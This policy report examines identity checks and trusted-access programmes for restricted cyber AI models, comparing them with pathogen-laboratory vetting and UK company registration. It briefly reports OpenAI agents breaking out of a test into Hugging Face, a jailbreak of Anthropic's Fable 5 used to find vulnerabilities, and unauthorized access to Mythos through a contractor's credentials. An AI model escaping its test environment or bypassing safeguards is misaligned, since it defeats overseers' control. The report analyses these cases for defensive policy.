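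Still, there is good evidence that wrongful refusals happen. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had also faced persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model built to refuse less.

### Monitoring, and customers who want no records

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for chosen users or projects, and on newer models the user must also select it for each request. Software then screens requests for signs of abuse and can block them, slow them down or pass them to a less capable model. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added checks on whether the model's actions match what the user has permission to do. By default, requests sent by a customer's software must also come from an approved network, so someone who stole the customer's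 access key couldn't use it outside that network.

Logs can reveal misuse that a filter examining one request at a time might miss. If an attacker split a break-in into twenty harmless-looking requests over a week, an investigator with the whole week's log could see the pattern. Logs can also help OpenAI find out whose account produced a piece of malicious code that a victim supplies after an attack.

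Some business customers use a service called zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. This protects customers who use a model for security work. If a bank asks a model to examine its payment system, for example, the answers will list weaknesses the bank hasn't yet repaired, and a hacker who stole them from OpenAI could use them to attack the bank. However, malicious users are harder to catch without these records.

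OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its more permissive models for customers with zero data retention, because it couldn't see how they used the models. It had a similar concern about customers who reach its models through another company's platform. Both restrictions have since eased. Zero data retention still requires its own approval, but a project that has it can use GPT-6 Cyber after setting up Private Safety Processing, presumably a way to screen requests without storing them as usual. Amazon's cloud platform now offers GPT-5.6 Sol to Blue users and GPT-5.6 Cyber to Red users.

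Checking users can't prevent harm that the model causes without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The user was OpenAI, which would have passed any identity check. GPT-6 Cyber's training included an exercise that imitated the incident. In OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. This is a large improvement in the model's obedience if it holds up outside the company's tests, but it doesn't measure whether users are honest.

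### Losing access

Individuals can lose approval without any misuse if they let a paid plan lapse, switch off the required account security or remove their last security key. OpenAI tightened its security rules in steps during 2026 and gave existing members until 1 October to register a physical key. Anyone who loses access over account security must fix the problem, pass the identity check again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

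OpenAI has also withdrawn access from some Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its own verification process, for which it apologised. The withdrawal suggests that the fault had let people through without a proper check. The affected users had to reapply under the current rules, which may be stricter than those in force when they first joined.

Applicants have few ways to appeal a refusal. They can sometimes retry the identity check, but OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the result or explain which check they failed. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum by a member since April, describes how the member's work address wasn't eligible for the new security setting, so support staff suggested a personal account. The member opened one and passed the identity check, but was still refused. Another post, *Possible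 bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, describes a user who lost approval in July when a paid plan lapsed and then couldn't get through verification again. Two complaints can't establish how often this happens, but both are consistent with OpenAI's own description of what its support staff can do.

Appeals matter because even an accurate check will turn away mostly honest people when honest applicants greatly outnumber criminals. Suppose 5,000 people apply and 50 of them are criminals. A good check might stop 45 of the criminals and wrongly reject 5 percent of the honest applicants, or about 250 people. Roughly 85 percent of those rejected would then be honest, and the five criminals who got through would still need watching. A company that never reconsiders a rejection won't learn how many honest people it has turned away.

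Organisations are also in a weak position, because the addendum lets OpenAI suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. A hospital that had built its security work around GPT-6 Cyber could lose the model overnight. OpenAI must be able to suspend an account quickly when a criminal controls it, but this power would be easier to defend if a second person at OpenAI had to review each suspension within, say, a week.

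### Who answers for an employee

OpenAI approves an organisation and leaves much of the choice of users to it. The organisation may give access only to its own staff who have a valid need, and it is responsible for everything done through its approved accounts and keys. If an employee misuses the access and a third party claims damages, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. The organisation therefore has a strong financial reason to choose users carefully.

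How easily an employee can be identified depends on how they connect. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, an administrator enables Daybreak for named users or groups. Programs that connect directly to a model use a project's key. If ten engineers share a project, OpenAI would know which project sent a suspicious request, but only the employer could work out which engineer was responsible, and only if it kept its own records.

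Security requirements also differ between individuals and organisations. An individual Blue user must have a physical key, while under the terms OpenAI announced in May, an organisation could instead attest that its own login system resists phishing. The organisation can then reach the more dangerous tier. This is defensible, since a large company may have a security department and strict login rules, but OpenAI relies on the company's own statement for something it checks directly when a freelancer applies.

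Security and consulting firms that partner with OpenAI, such as CrowdStrike, IBM and Accenture, may use Daybreak models in their products and in work for clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the model stays with the approved partner and that clients don't get direct access. But a client can receive the results, including a list of weaknesses and perhaps a working exploit. OpenAI's list of approved organisations would include the partner, and the partner would be mainly responsible for knowing who the client is.

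### Anthropic's shorter list

Anthropic began with far fewer users. In April it was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it thought the model too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The access programme is called Project Glasswing. For the later Mythos 5, the federal government helped decide who could have access.

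A list of 40 organisations can cover many people. If each organisation gave 50 employees access, the model would have 2,000 users, about as many as a programme that admitted "thousands" of individuals might have. But Anthropic would have only 40 contracts to manage and 40 security departments to call in an emergency.

The two companies' methods also differ for outsiders. A freelance researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue and will get an answer, even if it is an unexplained refusal. When a company chooses the members itself, someone it never considered has no decision to appeal. Choosing members this way can exclude useful people, such as a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that thousands of businesses depend on, but who has no security department and no contact at an AI company.

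Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI does some of this itself. It selected the first GPT-6 Cyber customers from organisations it had already approved for Red, and it doesn't let individuals apply for that tier. But it also offers a lower tier to people who would never appear on a list of selected organisations.

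The best argument for admitting only a short list of users applies in the first weeks after a powerful model appears. If the model can find hundreds of serious flaws, maintainers of the affected software need time to repair them before many others can look for the same flaws. Once the flaws are repaired, the case for keeping out a qualified freelancer is much weaker. Google seems to be taking a similar approach with its Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

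### How pathogen laboratories do it

The Federal Select Agent Program has much stricter rules for individual users than any of these companies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it. It covers some 60 pathogens and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Roughly 240 organisations were registered in the early 2020s, among them universities, companies and government laboratories.

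A laboratory that wants to work with one of these agents first appoints a "responsible official", who must have the authority to make colleagues follow the rules. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks the backgrounds of the people the laboratory names. The law excludes several groups, including fugitives and people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The laboratory's registration and each person's clearance last at most three years.

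Inspectors can visit before the laboratory is registered and may return without warning. They check its inventory, which must record where each sample came from, where it is stored, and who removed it and when. The laboratory needs approval before it sends a sample elsewhere, and it must report any theft, loss or accidental release immediately. A person the programme turns down has 180 days to appeal in writing, and an organisation has 30 days.

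Vetting can't guarantee that an approved user is safe. Many of the current rules date from the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a registry would have approved. Since 2012, laboratories holding the most dangerous agents have had to assess their staff's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards.

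### What would work for software

Clearing people one by one would transfer well to AI. An AI company could require every user of its most dangerous model to log in personally, including the ten engineers who now share a project. Automated tools that run overnight would be harder to fit in, but the company could make one named engineer responsible for each. An expiry date on each clearance would also help, because the company would have to ask again what the user is working on. Three years would be too long, given that OpenAI released four cyber models between April and November.

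The responsible official would be equally useful. An organisation's administrator already controls who can use Daybreak, but managing a software account is different from being responsible for colleagues' conduct. The FBI check is harder to copy because a private company can't search federal criminal records as the FBI can, and many of its customers live abroad.

Inspection could work better for AI than for microbiology labs. A microbiologist can grow a culture with nobody watching, but every request to a model on OpenAI's servers passes through OpenAI's systems. If the company keeps the records, it can examine a user's whole history without an on-site visit. It can't do this if someone steals the model and runs it on other computers.

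The inventory transfers least well from biology to AI. Even in biology it has limits, since a scientist can take a trace from a vial and grow more without changing the number of vials. Laboratories can also lose track of what they have. In 2014, government scientists found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a Maryland storage room where nobody was supposed to keep any. Software is even easier to copy, and a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft.

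Users of a hosted model normally have no copy of it to declare, but they keep its outputs. When a laboratory leaves the Select Agent Program, it must destroy its samples or transfer them to another registered laboratory. OpenAI can close a user's account, but an exploit the user has already downloaded will still work on any computer where the flaw hasn't been fixed.

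## Proving who a registrant is

Before approving an applicant, an AI company or state office must establish several facts. Suppose Ines Marlow applies for a restricted cyber model on behalf of Kestrel, a fictional penetration-testing firm. Her passport must be genuine and belong to her. Kestrel must have asked her to apply, and its owners must be the people it names. Six months after approval, the person using the account must also still be Marlow.

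| Claim | Usual check | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| The document is genuine | Security features, or the chip in a passport | Forgery |
| The applicant is its holder | A live selfie compared with the photograph | A borrowed identity or a faked face |
| She acts for the organisation | Company records, or a call to the company | An invented company, or a copy of a real one |
| These people own the organisation | Ownership filings | Shell companies and paid front men |
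| The person using the account is the one who passed the check | A hardware key | Resold accounts, stolen credentials and insiders |

### Documents and faces

A modern passport has a chip that stores the holder's photograph and details, and a digital signature from the government that issued it. A phone can read the chip, and software can check the signature. If a forger changed one letter of the name, the signature would no longer match. A photograph of a driving licence is weaker evidence, because the software has to judge from the picture whether the card is real.

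Marlow takes a live selfie to show that the passport is hers. Software compares it with the stored photograph and looks for signs of a mask, a replayed video or a computer-generated face. Its developers have to keep improving it as forgeries improve, but no improvement will stop people from lending their identities. A student can be correctly verified with his own passport and selfie, then sell the approved account.

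Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie, checked by a firm called Persona, before it unlocks certain features, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. It can also demand identification when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It bans accounts that fail. Customers who show no such signs and don't want those features may never have to prove who they are.

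### British directors before and after identity checks

An AI company checking whether Kestrel exists will probably start with a public company register. The UK's register, Companies House, is useful evidence on what identity checks can achieve because it operated without them for most of its history.

Forming a company in the UK used to be quick and cheap, and the person filing could be anywhere in the world, according to *A Practical Guide to Identity Verification* (Sheldon, 2026). In 2021 the tax authority seized £26.5 million in pandemic wage subsidies from four fake companies that each claimed to have dozens of employees. *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (Realtid, 2026) reports that some directors had names such as Donald Duck. Fraudsters also copied real businesses. *UK business registry says yes chef to hundreds of cloned IDs* (Biometric Update) describes how the London chef Alexis Gauthier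 found a fake company registered at his restaurant's address. In those years, an AI company that looked up an applicant in the register could confirm little more than that someone had filed the registration form.

Compulsory checks began on 18 November 2025. New directors had to verify their identities before taking up the post. Existing directors had until their company's next annual statement, which the company can't file until all of them are verified. Directors can verify through a government app or an approved professional such as an accountant. Each person then receives a code that links all their directorships, so an investigator can follow one individual across many companies.

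A year later, 88.1 percent of companies had complied, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). About 83 percent of appointments on the register, or 12.18 million, were verified, leaving roughly 2.5 million unverified. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The registrar also said better detection had stopped more than 2,700 suspicious attempts to form a company.

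The register is clearly more accurate than it was. It is harder to say how much fraud has fallen, because the 75,000 would include an honest director who only corrected a misspelt street name.

Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* tried to estimate the number of false directors by looking at companies that had stopped filing. It found 52,397 companies that were well overdue with their annual statements on 1 September 2026 but had not been similarly late a year before. By 19 September, 13,401 had filed. In another 5,321, every director had verified for some other company. That left 33,675 companies, about 1 percent of those examined, with at least one director who showed no sign of having verified. Realtid rightly points out that a late filing doesn't prove a director is fake. Some of these directors may be ill, abroad or disorganised, so the remaining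 companies are better treated as worth investigating than counted as frauds.

The checks also gave fraudsters a reason to recruit more real people as directors instead of inventing them. Nine months before the checks became compulsory, Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use "muppets" to commit corporate fraud* (2025) predicted that criminals would make this switch, often recruiting through Facebook. Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live* quotes the fraud expert Graham Barrow, who told The Times that people were earning £500 to front a company by the time the rules took effect. He had already seen a significant increase in British directors fronting companies controlled from overseas.

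A criminal can pay a front man to act as director, and the front man can pass the identity check with his own passport and face. If Kestrel were such a company, Companies House would list it with a verified officer, and an AI company might be reassured by that. The fraud would still be riskier than before, because the police would have a real person to question. But a front man who verifies his identity has himself met the identity rules, and the penalties for breaking them are small anyway. The first three directors convicted under the rules paid fines of £80 to £307. According to Realtid, one of the three had verified his own identity but had failed to stop an unverified colleague from continuing to act as a director.

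### Who owns the company

To find out who is paying a front man, an investigator needs to know the company's beneficial owner. Britain's identity checks cover "people with significant control", generally those with more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes. The United States has moved away from identifying beneficial owners.

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. FinCEN made the exemption final in August 2026, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

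AI companies lost nothing directly, because the law had never let them search FinCEN's register. Investigators lost a way to trace an American shell company after its account has been misused. New York's DIGIT office will collect lists of developers' owners but will have no federal list of American companies' owners to compare them with.

American banks must still identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company that opens an account, plus one person who runs it. If five investors each owned 20 percent of Kestrel, its bank would record the manager and perhaps none of the owners, while New York's 5 percent rule for developers would cover all five. A bank may also accept what the customer tells it unless it has reason to doubt the information. Since February 2026, FinCEN has let banks skip the repeat check when an existing customer opens another account, as WilmerHale explains. This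 saves a lot of pointless paperwork, but a bank could take longer to notice that a company has new owners.

Anthropic's September report accuses MiniMax, a Chinese AI laboratory, of using a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models. The shell company had no obvious link to MiniMax. Anthropic said it was suspicious because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own. This evidence is suggestive at best, but it came from watching what the shell company sold, and checking the company's papers at sign-up would probably have revealed nothing.

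### The person at the keyboard

Even if Marlow and Kestrel pass every check, someone else may use the account later. A hardware key is the strongest common defence. It contains a secret number that never leaves the device. When Marlow logs in, the website sends a random message, the key signs it with the secret number, and the website confirms the signature. A thief in another country who knew her password still could not log in.

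The key proves only that somebody has the device. Marlow could give it to a colleague, or log in herself and let a stranger type. Some keys require a PIN or a fingerprint, which helps if the key is stolen but doesn't stop an owner who wants to share access.

Software connections are more exposed because a program usually proves its identity with an API key, a line of text that anyone can copy. Anthropic describes hackers who took AI keys from companies they broke into and used one key, registered to a genuine customer, to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

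People outside an approved list have also gained access to a restricted model. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg, which broke the story, saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Its source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity.

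Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. Its statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access", so the company may have learned of the intrusion from journalists, about two weeks after it began.

No one in this case needed forged identity documents. Anthropic had reason to trust the contractor, and the contractor presumably knew its own employee, so better vetting of organisations would have done little good. A physical security key for each user might have helped, as might an alarm when one person's credentials showed the activity of several people.

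### The accounts that copied Claude

The largest published example of false identities at an AI company involved models open to the paying public. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, then training their own models on its answers.

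| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account's use would have caught few of them.

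Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with "high confidence" from internet addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic therefore worked out who the users were from what they did after signing up. It then tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which fraudsters had exploited most. The abuse of security research programmes is worrying because trusted access programmes are meant to admit security researchers.

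None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Liu (2026) also asked all three for comment in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of similar campaigns, and China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). After US officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model to build its Kimi K3, some experts pointed to the lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

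Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it used the February post to argue for export controls on chips. It published totals and a description of its methods but not the account records, so outsiders can't check which laboratory was behind which account. It is much easier to believe that somebody ran thousands of accounts under false names than that a particular laboratory did, because the first claim only requires Anthropic to have read its own logs correctly.

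The problem grew after the stricter checks. In its September report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with traffic peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. By October, the company was reporting better results from changing what Claude reveals about its reasoning. Early figures showed that this left copiers with 90 to 99 percent less data to harvest, according to EconoTimes. These are Anthropic's own numbers, but if they hold up, making Claude's answers less useful to copiers worked better than trying to establish who was asking.

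Anthropic saw no such attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Limiting access to a short list of known organisations probably keeps out this kind of mass fraud, although a few curious people got in using one contractor's credentials.

### A true name and a bad purpose

All five claims about Marlow could be true even if she were planning to rob one of Kestrel's clients. Identity checks show who she is and, at best, what she has done before.

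Past conduct can also mislead. Anthropic describes a hacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. A reviewer who saw those payments on an application would probably have counted them in his favour, because companies pay bounties to researchers who report flaws honestly.

Knowing a user's employer isn't enough to establish the user's intent. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have been used for either medicine or weapons. Anthropic concluded that software can't reliably judge a user's intent in such technical fields, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

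A verified name is useful even when the company can't tell whether a trusted user has bad intentions. The company can exclude people with relevant convictions, stop a banned user from returning under another email address, and tell the police whom to look for. An employee who knows this may decide not to attempt misuse.

### Screening a hundred thousand applicants

Even an accurate check flags mostly honest people when malicious applicants are rare, but a second review of the flagged applications can correct much of the error. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access, 100 are malicious, and the check catches 90 percent of the malicious applicants but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

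| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Admitted | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only about 8 percent of the people it flags are malicious, because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1.

A company that refused every flagged applicant would turn away 999 honest people. It could instead have a person review each flagged application. At half an hour each, the 1,089 reviews would take about 545 hours, or roughly 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. A company that sells access to frontier models could easily afford this.

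If the reviewer were as accurate as the first check and made independent mistakes, the company would still refuse 81 malicious applicants and about 10 honest ones, so almost 90 percent of refusals would be correct. But the reviewer would also wrongly clear nine malicious applicants, so 19 would get in instead of 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can do. It surely is for help with code review, but for a model that can write working exploits, the company might prefer to refuse more honest people.

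It is also optimistic to assume that the software and the reviewer make independent mistakes. A borrowed passport and a convincing company website may fool both for the same reasons. A second check adds most when it uses different evidence, such as a client confirming by phone that they hired Kestrel.

No company can measure the 90 percent directly, because that would require knowing how many malicious applicants it had admitted. It could send in testers with false papers and count how many got through, but real criminals may be better or worse than the testers at getting through. Any of the ten who got in could also resell their account, and one resold account can serve hundreds of people.

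### The case against checking everyone

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued against broad know-your-customer duties for AI. The institute accepts such checks in limited settings, such as when a laboratory releases its best systems early to a few partners, but objects to a general duty to identify and monitor customers whose work touches a risky field.

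One objection is that it's unclear where the duty would begin, since "cyber-related activity" could cover an exploit developer or an office manager who installs software updates. A company facing penalties for missing a dangerous customer would sensibly report every doubtful case. Cato expects some firms to avoid security work altogether as a result, which would leave fewer people looking for flaws.

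Cato relies heavily on the record of American banks, which must report cash transactions above $10,000 and identify the people involved. In a single year, it says, these and related duties cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. That is roughly one investigation per 100,000 reports, at more than $200 million per investigation. Criminals split their deposits to stay below the limit, and AI users could more easily split a task between accounts or run an openly released model on their own computers. Cato would prefer governments to try heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security practices first.

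The banking figures are weaker evidence than they look because they count investigations by only one agency. The FBI and others use the same reports, and a report can help with a case that began somewhere else. IRS criminal investigators have said that most of the cases they recommend for prosecution involve someone named in a bank report. The figures also leave out criminals who avoid banks because of the checks, and nobody knows how many there are.

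The comparison also conflates checking identities with reporting to the government. Banks report their customers' transactions, but OpenAI can check Marlow's passport without telling the government anything. Most of those 28 million reports have no counterpart in a trusted access programme. A law could require identity checks without routine reporting, which would avoid much of the cost that Cato describes.

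Cato imagines a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang member typing the same request, and notes that nobody could tell them apart without more information about the users. This example supports verification, and OpenAI gives the same reason for its access programme. Cato answers that honest firms will tell the truth while criminals lie, so the checks would select for candour. That is a good argument against relying on application forms, but it is less persuasive if the AI company can call the hospital to confirm what an applicant says.

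Heavier penalties wouldn't replace identification, either. A court can punish a hacker only after someone has worked out who the hacker is.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Even one bank's stored requests could help a hacker, and Cato warns that a legal duty to keep such records would collect the weak points of thousands of firms in one place. Researchers and journalists might stop making legitimate requests if they knew officials could read them later. Some would move to foreign or openly released models, where no American company could see their requests.

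Large registers of personal data do leak. In March 2026 Companies House found a flaw in its filing website that could have shown logged-in users other directors' home addresses, dates of birth and email addresses. An update in October 2025 had introduced the flaw, according to LexisNexis' *Companies House issues update on WebFiling security issue* (2026). It could also have let users change other companies' details and file documents in those companies' names, according to ICAS's *Companies House issues security statement regarding WebFiling security issue* (2026). The flaw was present for about five months, while Companies House was spending heavily on verifying identities.

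Companies House said that passwords and identity-verification data had stayed secure. By contrast, the messaging service Discord disclosed in 2025 that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected mainly to check ages. Such a breach is hard to remedy because people cannot change their face or date of birth as they would a stolen password. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Persona for identity checks, so one successful attack on that firm could affect applicants to both.

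Cato makes a strong case against identifying everyone who uses a chatbot for security questions. But for the few models that can find and exploit hundreds of serious flaws, the possible harm is greater and there are far fewer people to check. An AI company could still reduce the privacy risk by deleting passport images after the check, keeping only the result, and storing identities separately from users' requests.

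### Proving one fact at a time

Cryptography can let a registry collect less information about registrants. With a selective disclosure credential, Marlow can prove one fact about herself without revealing the others.

Suppose a professional body issues a registrant a digital credential listing her name, date of birth, nationality, employer and qualification as a penetration tester. The issuer adds a random string to each fact and runs the two through a hash function, which produces a short code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The issuer then signs the list of five codes.

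To prove her qualification, Marlow sends the signed list, the line stating her qualification and the random string that belongs to that line. The AI company recalculates the code for the line, finds it on the list and confirms the issuer's signature. It learns nothing from the other four codes because it doesn't have their random strings. If the codes were calculated without random strings, the company could find her birth date by calculating the code for each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century until one matched.

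A more advanced method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets Marlow prove something about a fact without revealing the fact itself. She could show that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth, or that her nationality is on a permitted list without naming it. In June 2026, Anthropic couldn't tell whether its users' nationalities were on such a list. Her phone can also generate a new proof each time. With the simpler method, two companies could compare records, recognise the same signed list and link her accounts.

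These credentials are becoming practical. European Union law requires member states to offer citizens digital identity wallets with selective disclosure by the end of 2026. But a credential only proves that an issuer vouched for a fact. If the professional body failed to check Marlow's qualification, her credential could be false and still pass verification. She could also lend someone the phone that holds the credential, just as the student sold his account. And many useful facts have no obvious issuer. In most countries nobody licenses penetration testers, and no authority can certify a person's good intentions.

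Privacy also makes it harder to ban people. If OpenAI knew only that a user was a qualified tester, it couldn't recognise someone it had banned the week before. A credential can solve this by generating a fixed pseudonym for each company, so Marlow would always appear to OpenAI under one code and to Anthropic under another. OpenAI could then ban her code permanently, but it couldn't warn Anthropic about her, because neither company would know that the two codes belonged to the same person. When Anthropic investigated the accounts that copied Claude, it relied partly on other companies that had seen the same users.

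After a serious attack, the police would want to know who was behind a pseudonym. The issuer of pseudonymous credentials could keep a sealed record that links each pseudonym to a person and open it only under a court order. This is better than giving every AI company a copy of a registrant's passport, but the issuer's record would again be a valuable target for thieves.

Credentials might also let Kestrel prove that none of its owners is on a sanctions list without naming any of them. This would first require a reliable record of who the owners are, and FinCEN has stopped collecting one for American companies.

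## The US government's approved list for Anthropic's Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to verify the nationality of every user of two models, according to Outlook Business. It switched both models off instead. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department waived the nationality test for one of them, but only for people whose employer was on an approved list.

### From the order to the reversal

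Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyber-attacks, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forbidding the company to give either model to foreign nationals without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those on Anthropic's staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it received the letter at 5:21 pm and was disabling both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

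Two weeks of talks followed. Fortune (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that certain organisations could use Mythos 5 again; Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

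### The jailbreak behind the order

Lutnick's official reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't explain how this might happen. He threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

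The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote publicly that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable 5 back on sale (InfoQ, 2026). Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that the reports of this motive rest on anonymous sources.

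Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the grounds for it. In its first statement, it described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government withdrew models for faults this small, no developer could release a new one.

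By 30 June Anthropic's tests had shown that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic also acknowledged, as its first statement had not, that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

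If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't have got from a weaker model, and a worldwide shutdown was far out of proportion. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and only on the examples in Amazon's report, so they don't show what a more patient attacker might have extracted with a similar method. Anthropic's case is better documented than the government's, mainly because Commerce didn't set out its technical evidence in the letter.

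Many people in the industry suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as companies, couldn't tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's publicity, arguing that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it.

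### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States. It usually does this through public rules, but it can also privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Anthropic received such a notice, called an "is informed" letter.

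Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a chip designer in California who gives a controlled blueprint to a Brazilian colleague in the same office has exported it to Brazil under this rule. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

Whether this rule covers Fable 5 depends on what counts as a release. The Brazilian engineer could take the blueprint home, but a Fable 5 user only receives answers to questions and never sees the model's weights or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote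 access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

Commerce's best reply would be that a laboratory with enough of a model's answers can train a copy, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, rejects this argument. The regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison may understate how practical it has become to copy a model. Still, copying takes a huge number of exchanges, and the order would have covered a Canadian who asked one question.

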